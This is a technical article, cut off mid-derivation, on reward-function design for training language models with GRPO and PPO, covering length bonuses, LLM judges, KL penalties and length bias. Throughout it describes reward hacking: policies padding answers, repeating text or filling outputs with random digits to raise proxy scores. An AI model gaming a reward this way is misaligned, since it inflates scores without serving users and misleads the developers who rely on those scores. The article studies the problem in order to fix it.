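# Three mistakes in designing reward functions: rewarding length, scoring subjective quality with one number, and adding rewards on different scales

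## What a reward function does during training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, a rule called the reward function assigns a number to the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. In a classic exercise such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, the reward function is easy to write because the pole is either up or down. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, somebody has to decide what makes one answer better than another and express that as a number, even though much of what people want from an answer has no existing measure.

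Developers usually apply reinforcement learning late in training. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. It then learns from example dialogues to answer questions instead of continuing them. The RLHF Book (2026), Nathan Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, explains that this second stage pushes the model towards particular tokens, while reinforcement learning trains it on whole responses, with information about which are better and which to avoid.

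### Sample, score, update

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Given a prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response, and it answers by drawing one response from that distribution. In each training step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward function gives each response a number, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that the higher-scoring responses become more probable. The next step starts from the slightly altered policy.

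Suppose a company is training an assistant to answer customers' technical questions, and one customer writes that their router drops its connection every ten minutes. One sampled response names the setting at fault, another recommends a restart, and a third apologises at length. If the first response gets the highest reward, the update raises the probability of its tokens, making that response more likely relative to the other two. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the update can also change its answers to questions about printers.

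Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the quantity that this procedure tries to maximise, which is the average reward over the responses that the policy produces. Its gradient leads to an update of this shape:

change in parameters ∝ weight × (direction that makes the sampled response more probable)

The reward affects the update only through the weight. A positive weight makes the response more likely, a negative weight makes it less likely, and the further the weight is from zero, the larger the change. The weight doesn't indicate why a response scored well. In the simpler algorithms, every token of a response gets the same weight, so a pointless sentence inside a good answer becomes more likely along with the rest. Because the update uses sampled responses, training cannot reward a behaviour that the policy never produces.

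### Where the number comes from

A reward model is a neural network that learns from comparisons. People (or another model) look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the network learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

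When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choice people actually made. This loss is 0.31 if the preferred response leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point, and the correction is larger when it trails. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged because they depend only on the differences between scores, so a reward model's score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

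An LLM judge needs no such training. It is a language model that receives written grading instructions, the customer's question and one or more responses, and returns a verdict. The RLHF Book reprints a well-known judging prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, with instructions to compare two answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard length. To get a reward, a designer can instead ask the judge to grade a single response, say from 1 to 10. Lambert notes that judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests built for reward models, but the designer doesn't have to collect preferences to use them.

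The third source is a programmed check, which compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on these rewards, and many add a small reward for format, such as placing the reasoning between designated markers before the answer. DeepSeek R1 and Magistral also received a reward for staying in one language while reasoning.

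Each source loses part of what the designer cares about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes all three as lossy compression. A reward model reduces many people's context-dependent preferences to one number. An AI judge adds its own blind spots and linguistic biases to the reward. A programmed check is objective but narrow. If it inspects only the final answer, a sound derivation and a lucky guess both get a reward of 1.

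### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The policy is already a capable model when reinforcement learning begins, and a careless run can damage it. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one samples responses from the current policy and averages the logarithm of (current probability / original probability). The result is zero if nothing has changed. It becomes large when the policy often produces text that the original model would hardly ever have written. Training then maximises

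average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, which the RLHF Book derives in full. For each prompt, the best attainable policy is

new probability of a response = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The argument is short. Solving the formula for the reward and substituting it back turns the objective into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy in the formula. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two policies are identical, so the formula gives the optimum.

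A small example shows how strongly the exponential favors higher rewards. Suppose the starting model gives response A with 10% probability and response B with 90%, and A's reward is one point higher. The optimal policy produces A 23% of the time with β = 1, 45% with β = 0.5, and 99.96% with β = 0.1. A real run may stop well short of this optimum, but the formula describes the policy that training pushes toward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so how closely a given β holds the policy to the starting model depends on the size of the rewards.

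Many developers of reasoning models now leave the penalty out. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among the examples, and explains that training runs became longer and that checked rewards proved harder to over-exploit than learned ones. That reasoning covers the checks but does not obviously extend to a judge's score that a designer adds to the same reward.

### From rewards to advantages

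Raw rewards make poor weights for training updates. If every response scores between 5 and 8, every weight is positive, so each update pushes up the probability of the sampled response, even a bad one, though less strongly than for a good one. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, the expected reward, and use the difference, called the advantage, as the weight. As long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates much less noisy.

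Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in most early work on human feedback, gets its baseline from a second large network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO also limits each update. Once the probability of a favoured token has risen by more than a set fraction (commonly 20%) since the policy generated the batch, PPO removes the incentive to raise it further.

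Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced, keeps the limit on updates and drops the second network. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group supplies its own baseline:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a judge scores four answers to the router question 8, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6. The squared deviations are 4, 0, 1 and 1, which average 1.5, so the standard deviation is the square root of 1.5, or about 1.22.

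| Answer | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the faulty setting | 8 | +2 | +1.63 |
| Lists several possible causes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends a restart | 5 | −1 | −0.82 |
| Apologises at length | 5 | −1 | −0.82 |

Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which gives advantages of 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71. These have the same signs and proportions as the advantages calculated by dividing by four.

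The policy becomes more likely to name the setting and less likely to apologise or suggest a restart. The answer that scored 6 is neither reinforced nor discouraged, but it would have had a positive advantage in a weaker group, because GRPO ignores the absolute level of a reward.

The formula also removes the size of the spread. If the judge had returned 6.02, 6.00, 5.99 and 5.99, the four advantages would have been the same, so differences that may be pure noise can move the policy as much as a clear gap in quality. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation for a related reason, but it gives less weight to hard prompts on which only one or two answers succeed.

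If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Many teams therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

During training, a program computes a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the quality the designer wants but usually cannot measure directly. Wang and colleagues write the proxy reward and the desired quality as separate functions of the same prompt and response, and call the difference between them the proxy gap. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward but leaves the desired quality unchanged or lowers it.

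The RLHF Book gives the example of a reward model that, through some accident of its training, assigns higher scores to text that repeats certain rare tokens. Eventually the policy samples a response with this repetition. The response scores above its group, so its advantage is positive, and the update makes the repetition more likely in the next batch. This requires no intention to cheat, because the update reinforces a gain from a scoring accident in the same way as a gain from a better answer.

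Reward hacking differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. With reward hacking, the policy may be getting better at earning the proxy reward on any prompt, because the flaw is in the reward itself. Lambert illustrates this with an experiment that Bai and colleagues published in 2022. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the two to train the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Since the other model was also a proxy, the experiment shows when two imperfect measures diverged, and the gap between them may well understate how far the policy was from what people wanted.

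### A draft reward for the support assistant

The company with the support assistant now has to write its reward function. Its support records contain the confirmed solution to many past questions, so a program can check whether a response gives the right fix. Correctness is not enough for a customer who cannot follow the explanation, and the company therefore asks an LLM judge for an overall score. A second program checks the format, for example whether the steps are numbered. Finally, early responses were too brief to be of use, so someone adds a small bonus for each word. The draft reads:

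reward = correctness (0 or 1) + judge's overall score (1 to 10) + format (0 or 1) + 0.01 × number of words

A correct, properly formatted answer of 200 words that the judge scores at 7 receives 1 + 7 + 1 + 2 = 11.

The draft contains three common mistakes, even though there is a sensible reason for each term. It rewards length whether or not the extra words help the customer, reduces subjective quality to one overall score, and adds rewards on different scales without any check on how much each will influence training.

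## What happens when longer answers earn more

The support company added 0.01 per word because its model's early answers were too brief to be useful. Developers of reasoning models have encouraged longer responses to improve reasoning. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that longer responses often go with a wider search for solutions, which can help. The study tested several ways of encouraging length and found that models could exploit reward functions that favoured it.

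In both cases the designer noticed that better answers tend to be longer, and so rewarded length. But that tendency held among responses the model wrote when length didn't affect its reward. Once length raises the reward, training reinforces whatever makes a response longer, including text that doesn't improve it. Under the draft reward, 100 extra words add as much reward as the correct fix.

### How far a bonus per token stretches a response

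A deliberately simple model shows how the growth can run away. Suppose the starting policy stops after each token with probability p. The probability that a response has exactly n tokens is then

P(n) = p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

and the mean length is 1/p. With p = 0.01, responses average 100 tokens.

Now add a reward of α for every token and keep a KL penalty of strength β. The optimal policy multiplies the old probability of each response by exp(reward / β) and rescales, so

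new P(n) ∝ (1 − p)^(n − 1) × exp(αn / β) ∝ qⁿ, where q = (1 − p) × exp(α / β)

This is the same kind of distribution as before, with q in place of 1 − p as the probability of continuing after each token. The new mean length is therefore

1 / (1 − q) = 1 / (1 − (1 − p) exp(α / β))

provided that q is below 1. It reaches 1 when α/β = −ln(1 − p), and from there on no finite mean exists. For p = 0.01 the threshold is about 0.01005.

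| α/β | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 111 |
| 0.005 | 198.5 |
| 0.009 | about 950 |
| 0.010 | about 19,900 |
| above 0.01005 | no finite mean |

Raising the bonus halfway to the threshold roughly doubles the length, while raising it from 0.009 to 0.010 multiplies the length by about 21. A designer who raises the bonus in small, equal steps would therefore see modest growth at first and then a sudden jump.

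If a policy never stops, its KL divergence from the starting policy grows by −ln(1 − p) per token, so the penalty subtracts 0.01005 × β from the objective for each token. When α is above this threshold, every further token adds more reward than the penalty subtracts, however long the response already is. Only the token limit, the maximum length that the training software allows, then stops responses from growing. With α/β = 0.02 and a limit of 2,000 tokens, half of the optimal policy's responses reach the limit and the mean length is about 1,950 tokens.

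If each word counts as one token, the draft reward keeps the mean response length finite only when β is above about 1. The other terms cannot change this because correctness, the judge's score and format together vary by at most 11 points. They can therefore change the relative weight of two responses only by a limited factor, while the factor for length has no upper bound. With a token limit, a large enough quality reward can still keep responses from growing to the limit, but the designer would have to work out how large it must be.

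This model assumes a constant probability of stopping, whereas real language models are much more likely to stop once they have answered the question. It also ignores the content of the tokens and describes the result of unlimited training, which a short run may never approach.

Some of these omissions make the model too optimistic. Suppose the starting policy occasionally gets stuck repeating one sentence, and its probability of stopping during such a loop is only 0.001 per token. Nearly all of its very longest responses will be loops, so the loops determine the threshold, which drops to about 0.001 however rarely they begin. A bonus that adds 11% to the average length in the table would then be roughly at the threshold for unlimited growth, and the extra length would come from repetition.

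### Why a tiny coefficient is no safeguard under GRPO

Making α very small limits the effect of length in the formula above, where the raw reward enters the objective. It doesn't help in GRPO when responses differ only in length, because GRPO first divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses to the router question tie on correctness, judge's score and format, and have 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens. The mean length is 110 tokens and the standard deviation is 22.4, so the rewards have a standard deviation of 22.4 × α. Each advantage is the response's difference from the mean length times α, divided by 22.4 × α, so α cancels.

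| Tokens | Length reward, α = 0.01 | Length reward, α = 0.0001 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.008 | −1.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.010 | −0.45 |
| 120 | 1.20 | 0.012 | +0.45 |
| 140 | 1.40 | 0.014 | +1.34 |

Dividing by three in the standard deviation gives advantages of ±1.16 and ±0.39, again regardless of α. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, so a small enough α does lose its effect, but few designers would choose one that small.

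A small coefficient helps when the responses differ in some other way. If the 80-token response is the only correct one and α is 0.0001, the advantages are 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.57, and length hardly matters. But ties are common. A correctness check gives four equal scores on any prompt that the policy always or never solves, and a judge that grades in whole numbers will often give tied scores too. A fully tied group would have no effect on the policy without the bonus, but with it the group trains the policy on length alone, with advantages as large as those in a group where correctness differs. Tied groups may also become more common during training as the policy learns to solve more of its prompts.

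Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, which restores the influence of α. When α is 0.0001, the four advantages shrink to ±0.003 and ±0.001. But the size of each update then depends directly on the scale of the raw rewards, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used implementation.

The pressure also doesn't ease as responses get longer. Four responses of 980, 1,000, 1,020 and 1,040 tokens have the same advantages as the four in the table, because subtracting the group mean removes the 900 tokens they have all gained. A KL penalty could counteract this pressure, but a designer may have to switch it on, because Hugging Face's library now sets β to zero by default, down from 0.04 in version 0.14.0.

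### A sign error and a run that stalled at the limit

It is easy to reward length by accident. Hugging Face's library, TRL, is open-source software for training language models, and its GRPO manual used to open with a short example for newcomers. According to a comment in the code, the reward favoured completions close to 20 characters long. The formula that Hugging Face printed for version 0.14.0 was

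reward = |20 − length|

which is the distance from the target. A completion of exactly 20 characters received 0, the lowest possible score. One of 30 characters received 10, and one of 1,000 received 980. An empty completion got 20, so in principle the policy could also raise its reward by writing less, but anything above 40 characters scored higher still. The README file of Hugging Face's *TRL* had the same formula, under a comment that called it a dummy reward function.

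The software would not have flagged the mistake, because the code is valid and a run that produced ever longer text would have shown a steadily rising reward. A reader caught it by working through the formula, and asked in the forum thread *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs* what they were missing, since the reward seemed to grow without bound as completions got longer. Another user replied that they had wondered the same thing and had raised an issue. By the time version 0.16.1 was the stable release, Hugging Face had put a minus sign in front of the formula in its development documentation, so the reward peaked at 0 for completions of 20 characters. The current example checks mathematical answers instead.

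The corrected formula can also fail. *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, a blog post, describes an attempt to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to write 20-character summaries of Reddit posts. The code was almost unchanged from the Hugging Face example. It used eight completions per prompt, a limit of 256 tokens and a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). Before the run had covered 1% of the dataset, the model was filling all 256 tokens with random numbers on every prompt. All eight completions then had the same length and the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped improving.

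The code in the post has the minus sign, so the longest completions scored worst, and the sign error doesn't explain the behaviour. The author's explanation is that the model fell into it while being pushed to write shorter completions. The cause may be a mismatch of units, because the reward counted characters while the limit counted tokens. The post describes the final outputs as 256 characters long, which implies one character per token, and such an output scores −236. Ordinary English prose has roughly four characters per token, so a prose completion that ran to the limit would have scored around −1,000. For a policy that often reached the limit, switching from words to digits therefore raised the score a lot, though stopping early would have raised it even more.

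Whatever caused the stall, it shows what happens to a run with a length bonus once all its responses reach the limit. Every response then earns the same length reward, so the bonus stops pushing responses to grow. Nothing pushes them to shrink either, because the policy no longer samples short responses that could score better. The correctness reward may not help, since a response cut off at the limit can lose its final answer. In the blog post's run, only the KL penalty still had any effect. Training reduced the divergence to about 0.05, and the reward stayed flat.

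### What fills the extra space

The simple model of length doesn't describe what the additional tokens contain. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) observed what these tokens contained in a model that solves mathematics problems by writing out its reasoning first. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on long worked solutions from a stronger model, then trained it with PPO on 7,500 problems, using a program to check the answers.

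Their reward used length more carefully than a bonus per token would. Correct answers always scored higher than wrong ones. Shorter correct answers scored higher than longer ones, to discourage waste, and longer wrong answers received a smaller penalty, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it had not found the solution. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The word "alternatively", which the researchers counted as a rough sign that the model was trying another approach, became less frequent. The pressure towards length was greatest when accuracy was low, as one would expect of a reward that favours length only in wrong answers.

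When Yeo and colleagues changed the settings so that the reward for a correct answer rose with its length, response length grew explosively. A penalty on repeated sequences of words made the reasoning shorter and improved benchmark results, which is good evidence that the repeated text had not been helping. By repeating text, a model can collect a length reward on problems it cannot solve. The model also lengthened its reasoning under a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the length terms were not the only cause of growth in these experiments.

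Padding is probably easier to learn than content, although the reasons for expecting this come more from how the algorithm works than from direct experiments. Training can reinforce only what the policy already samples. A support assistant will often restate the customer's problem, add another item to a list of possible causes or close with an offer of further help, but it will seldom produce an additional, relevant fact about a particular router. Padding also works for every prompt. A closing paragraph that earns extra reward on a router question earns it on a printer question too, so updates from thousands of prompts reinforce the same behavior, whereas the useful fact is different each time. Padding also carries little risk, because restating a correct answer doesn't make it wrong, while a new claim may be wrong and lose the response its correctness reward.

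The KL penalty further favors repetition over unusual but useful detail. Suppose the starting model restates its solution in one response out of ten and mentions a useful but obscure setting in one out of a thousand. Making the restatement nearly certain adds about ln 10 = 2.3 to the divergence, while making the setting nearly certain adds about ln 1,000 = 6.9. The restatement therefore incurs a smaller penalty, and it is also longer. Further restatements may add very little to the divergence, because repeated text is often highly predictable once it has begun.

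Rewarding a more meaningful unit than the token reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* also describes a reward for the number of reasoning actions in a solution, with an upper bound on that number to limit reward hacking.

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with emotion words. The model names the emotions of a person in a video clip, using any words. Its reward came from the standard metric for this task, which compares the model's words with those of human annotators and treats synonyms as equivalent, using emotion wheels (diagrams that group related emotions). Adding a synonym didn't lower the reward, and each extra word was another chance to match a label. If each word had an independent 20% chance of matching, a list of five would have a 67% chance of containing at least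 one match. As a result, the trained model produced long lists of redundant emotion words, which took longer to generate and were harder to read.

The lists raised the score very little. With no penalty for length, the model scored 68.39 on the test set. Lian and colleagues tested three penalties that reduced the reward for answers with more words than the annotators had used. All three stopped the overlong answers, and the model still scored between 67.60 and 68.05. Part of the loss, which is at most 0.8 points, probably reflects fewer lucky matches rather than poorer recognition of emotions, because the extra words had been inflating this same metric.

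## How a reward can favour length without a length term

If the support company deleted the 0.01 per word from its draft reward, the model could still learn to write longer and longer answers. The reward would still include a judge's score, and judges and reward models often score an answer higher for its length alone. The training algorithm can also favour longer answers, because many implementations divide each response's loss (the quantity that the optimiser minimises) by its number of tokens.

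### How a slight preference becomes a habit

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied how reward models trained on human preferences come to favour length. In one of the datasets it used, a collection of answers to open-ended questions called WebGPT, human raters preferred the longer of two answers 55.7% of the time, only slightly more often than chance.

Suppose a reward model learned nothing from these comparisons except which answer was longer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best fit scores the longer answer ln(0.557 / 0.443) = 0.23 points higher. If the starting policy writes a short answer and a long one equally often for a given prompt, then with a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the optimal policy would write the long answer 55.7% of the time, as often as the raters preferred it. Singhal and colleagues used β = 0.04, which is not unusually weak. At that strength,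 the 0.23-point difference multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(0.23 / 0.04), or about 300, and the optimal policy writes it 99.7% of the time.

Real reward models learn other things too, but length is among the easiest. Singhal and colleagues tracked how much higher a reward model scored the preferred answer in each pair over several passes of training. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, so the model was learning little from most of the data. It became confident mostly on pairs in which raters had preferred the longer answer. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer above the shorter one that raters preferred. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate than one with 7 billion.

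### Three datasets, and a reward for length alone

The preferences in the study's other two datasets came from different sources. Stack contains technical answers from the StackExchange forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both responses, one of them following an instruction such as "be unhelpful". For each dataset, the researchers trained a reward model and then used PPO to train a policy, both based on Llama-7B.

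In all three cases, responses became longer and the reward rose. To find out how much of the rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the responses from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward within each bucket. Any gain within a bucket must come from something other than length. The last column of the table shows the gain within buckets as a share of the total gain.

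| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Mean tokens before PPO | Mean tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the improvement in reward came from writing longer answers. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the original model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. The trained model wrote a long paragraph, adding that a fall could hurt, that some people may choose to lie still, and that certain medical conditions cause movement at night.

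The 2% is a rough estimate, because responses from before and after training overlapped so little in length that few buckets contained many of both. A stronger KL penalty held the mean length on WebGPT to 120 tokens, much closer to the original 100, and the share was 15%. On RLCD and Stack, where the stronger penalty hardly changed the mean length, the shares were 19% and 57%. Stack is the dataset closest to the support assistant's task, but its higher share is partly due to the token limit, because the original model's answers were already near the limit and could not grow much.

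A second experiment dispensed with the learned reward model. PPO received only this reward:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 120 for RLCD and 250 for Stack. Regardless of content, a response of exactly the target length scores 1 and one of half that length scores 0.5. The researchers used AlpacaFarm, a set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, to choose between the trained model's answer and the original model's on 500 test prompts.

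| Method | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% | 63% | 58% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 64% | 59% |
| Length reward without a KL penalty | 53% | 51% | 58% |
| Longest of eight original answers | 48% | 52% | 57% |

A reward that ignored an answer's content did about as well as one learned from tens of thousands of preferences. With 500 prompts, differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

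Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may prefer longer answers, so some of these wins may reflect that bias. The last two rows show that it cannot explain all of them. On WebGPT, the longest of eight original answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy with the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so training for length had changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. This fits the weaker results on WebGPT and RLCD without the penalty.

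### What happened when the researchers pushed back

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop the growth in length, first by changing PPO and later by changing the reward model's training data. Each cell in the following table gives the mean length in tokens, with the win rate against standard PPO in brackets.

| Intervention | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 230 (50%) | 94 (50%) | 257 (50%) |
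| Rescaled reward | 128 (49%) | 82 (41%) | 249 (46%) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 97 (43%) | 250 (45%) |
| Length penalty | failed | 72 (44%) | failed |
| Long outputs left out | 127 (48%) | failed | failed |
| Length-balanced preferences | no result | 82 (44%) | 148 (57%) |
| Added random pairs | 139 (49%) | 112 (44%) | 256 (58%) |
| Pairs selected by confidence | 141 (44%) | 97 (50%) | 244 (44%) |

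"Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training. The length penalty subtracted one standard deviation of the reward from the score of an output twice as long as the original average, and this prevented any progress on two of the three datasets. Replacing long outputs in each batch with other samples also failed on two datasets. Stricter versions of these constraints generally made convergence worse. If the reward model had recognised much besides length, the policy should have had other ways to raise its score.

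The modified versions of PPO that converged still produced longer responses than the original model on every dataset. The changes to the data are better evidence of the cause. Balancing meant discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model agreed with held-out human preferences only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5%, so it had learned almost nothing beyond length. On Stack, the balanced reward model still reached 61.9%, and the policy trained on it beat standard PPO while writing shorter answers than the original model (148 tokens against 203). On RLCD, balancing lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though longer answers no longer won more often in the data.

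The researchers also added random pairs, which mark a real answer to the prompt as better than an answer to some other prompt. These pairs train the reward model to favour relevant answers. This was the only change to the data that weakened the correlation with length on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. The policies still wrote more than the original model did.

Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves instead of using a separate reward model, also lengthened responses. Mean lengths rose to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD. PPO did not lengthen responses when the researchers used a reward model trained on preferences for harmless answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, and this model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. But the outputs eventually became strange in other ways.

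### Length bias in current reward models

These experiments used a small model from early 2023, and developers have since tried to remove length bias from their preference data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a standard ranking. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184) and a padded version of the correct one (477) for each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

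None of the five models did. The oldest, based on a network called DeBERTa, showed the familiar bias towards length. It did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, but often preferred the correct solution once it was padded, so it was responding to the padding rather than the mathematics. Several newer models had the opposite bias and scored correct solutions lower for being long, sometimes below concise wrong ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, which may explain the overcorrection. Length bias has therefore persisted, but a designer can no longer assume that it favours longer answers. The mathematics test also does not show how these models would score advice about a router.

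LLM judges can also favour length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on answers with added filler and found that three preferred the longer version, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and a Claude model leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12. A support company that switches judges could reverse the pressure on length without changing its grading instructions.

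Reward models that score each step of a solution have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues cite research that found a strong bias related to the length of individual steps. They also call the exploitation of style, particularly length, the most common form of reward hacking.

### Dividing the loss by the length of the response

The second source of pressure can arise even if the reward checks correctness perfectly. GRPO gives each response one advantage, but the loss is a sum over tokens, so the implementation needs a rule for combining the token terms. The original rule averages them within each response and then across responses. Each token's weight is therefore the response's advantage divided by the number of tokens in the response.

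For example, a group might have two correct answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. The correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong ones get 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1.

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, dividing by own length | Weight per token, dividing by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.010 | +0.001 |
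| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

With the original rule, the update pushes each token of the short wrong answer down ten times as hard as each token of the long one. Short wrong answers should therefore become rare sooner, leaving mostly long ones. Among correct answers, the short one gets the stronger reinforcement. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), accuracy determines which effect dominates, so a policy that is usually right drifts towards short answers and one that is usually wrong drifts towards long ones.

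Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead of the response's own length, as in the last column, and drops the division by the standard deviation. They wanted to explain why responses grew steadily longer during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Many researchers took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work, but Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by response length may account for part of it.

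"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising. When the reward levelled off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's. A Llama model showed a similar difference. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length but also makes another change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that division. Shorter wrong answers are, however, what one would expect from removing it.

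PPO's formula contains no such division, but Liu and colleagues found it in the code of all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including the one in Hugging Face's TRL. A team can therefore have the bias in its software without having chosen it. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every sequence fills a context of fixed length, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant.

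### Do wrong answers make responses longer?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) agree in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that wrong answers drive length, but they dispute this explanation. They point out that a longer response has a larger denominator but also more terms in the sum. In the table above, 100 tokens at −0.010 each and 1,000 tokens at −0.001 each both add up to −1.

Their own explanation of GRPO concerns the last token. Every finished response ends with a marker that stops generation. A negative advantage makes this marker less probable at that point, so the policy becomes more likely to continue writing, while a positive advantage makes it more likely to stop there. This argument does not depend on dividing by length.

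For PPO they offer a different argument, which does rely on averaging over the response. It assumes that the reward arrives only at the final token, that PPO's predictions of future reward change little from one token to the next, and that λ, a setting that controls how far back credit for the final reward reaches, is below 1. With λ = 0.95, a common choice, the credit shrinks by 5% with each token further from the end, so the total over all tokens cannot exceed about 20 times the difference between the final reward and PPO's prediction. If that difference is −1, the average is −0.20 over a response of 100 tokens and −0.02 over 1,000 tokens, so the long failure contributes a much smaller loss. With λ = 1, every token gets the full difference and the average no longer depends on length, though errors in the predictions then add up over long responses.

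To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a small reasoning model with PPO on four olympiad problems it never solved. Every response got a reward of −0.5. The responses grew longer as the loss fell. This is good evidence that responses can lengthen without any reward for better reasoning, though it comes from one model and four problems. It is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the optimiser adjusts the probabilities of tokens in responses the policy has already written and cannot simply select a length with a small loss.

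GRPO had the opposite effect on four unsolvable problems. All advantages were zero, so only the KL penalty remained, and the model's outputs collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. Under GRPO, a wrong answer can add to the pressure towards longer responses only if another response in its group scored higher.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict both papers: GRPO lengthens responses only when the correct ones are already longer than the wrong ones. They count the other tokens as well as the stop marker. A response of L tokens contains L − 1 tokens that continue the text and one that ends it. A negative advantage makes stopping less likely at the end, but it also makes the continuing tokens less likely, which favours stopping earlier. Subtracting the one from the other gives a net pressure of

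Σ advantage × (L − 2) = Σ advantage × L

because the advantages in a group sum to zero. When rewards are 0 or 1, this equals

N × σ × (mean length of correct responses − mean length of wrong responses)

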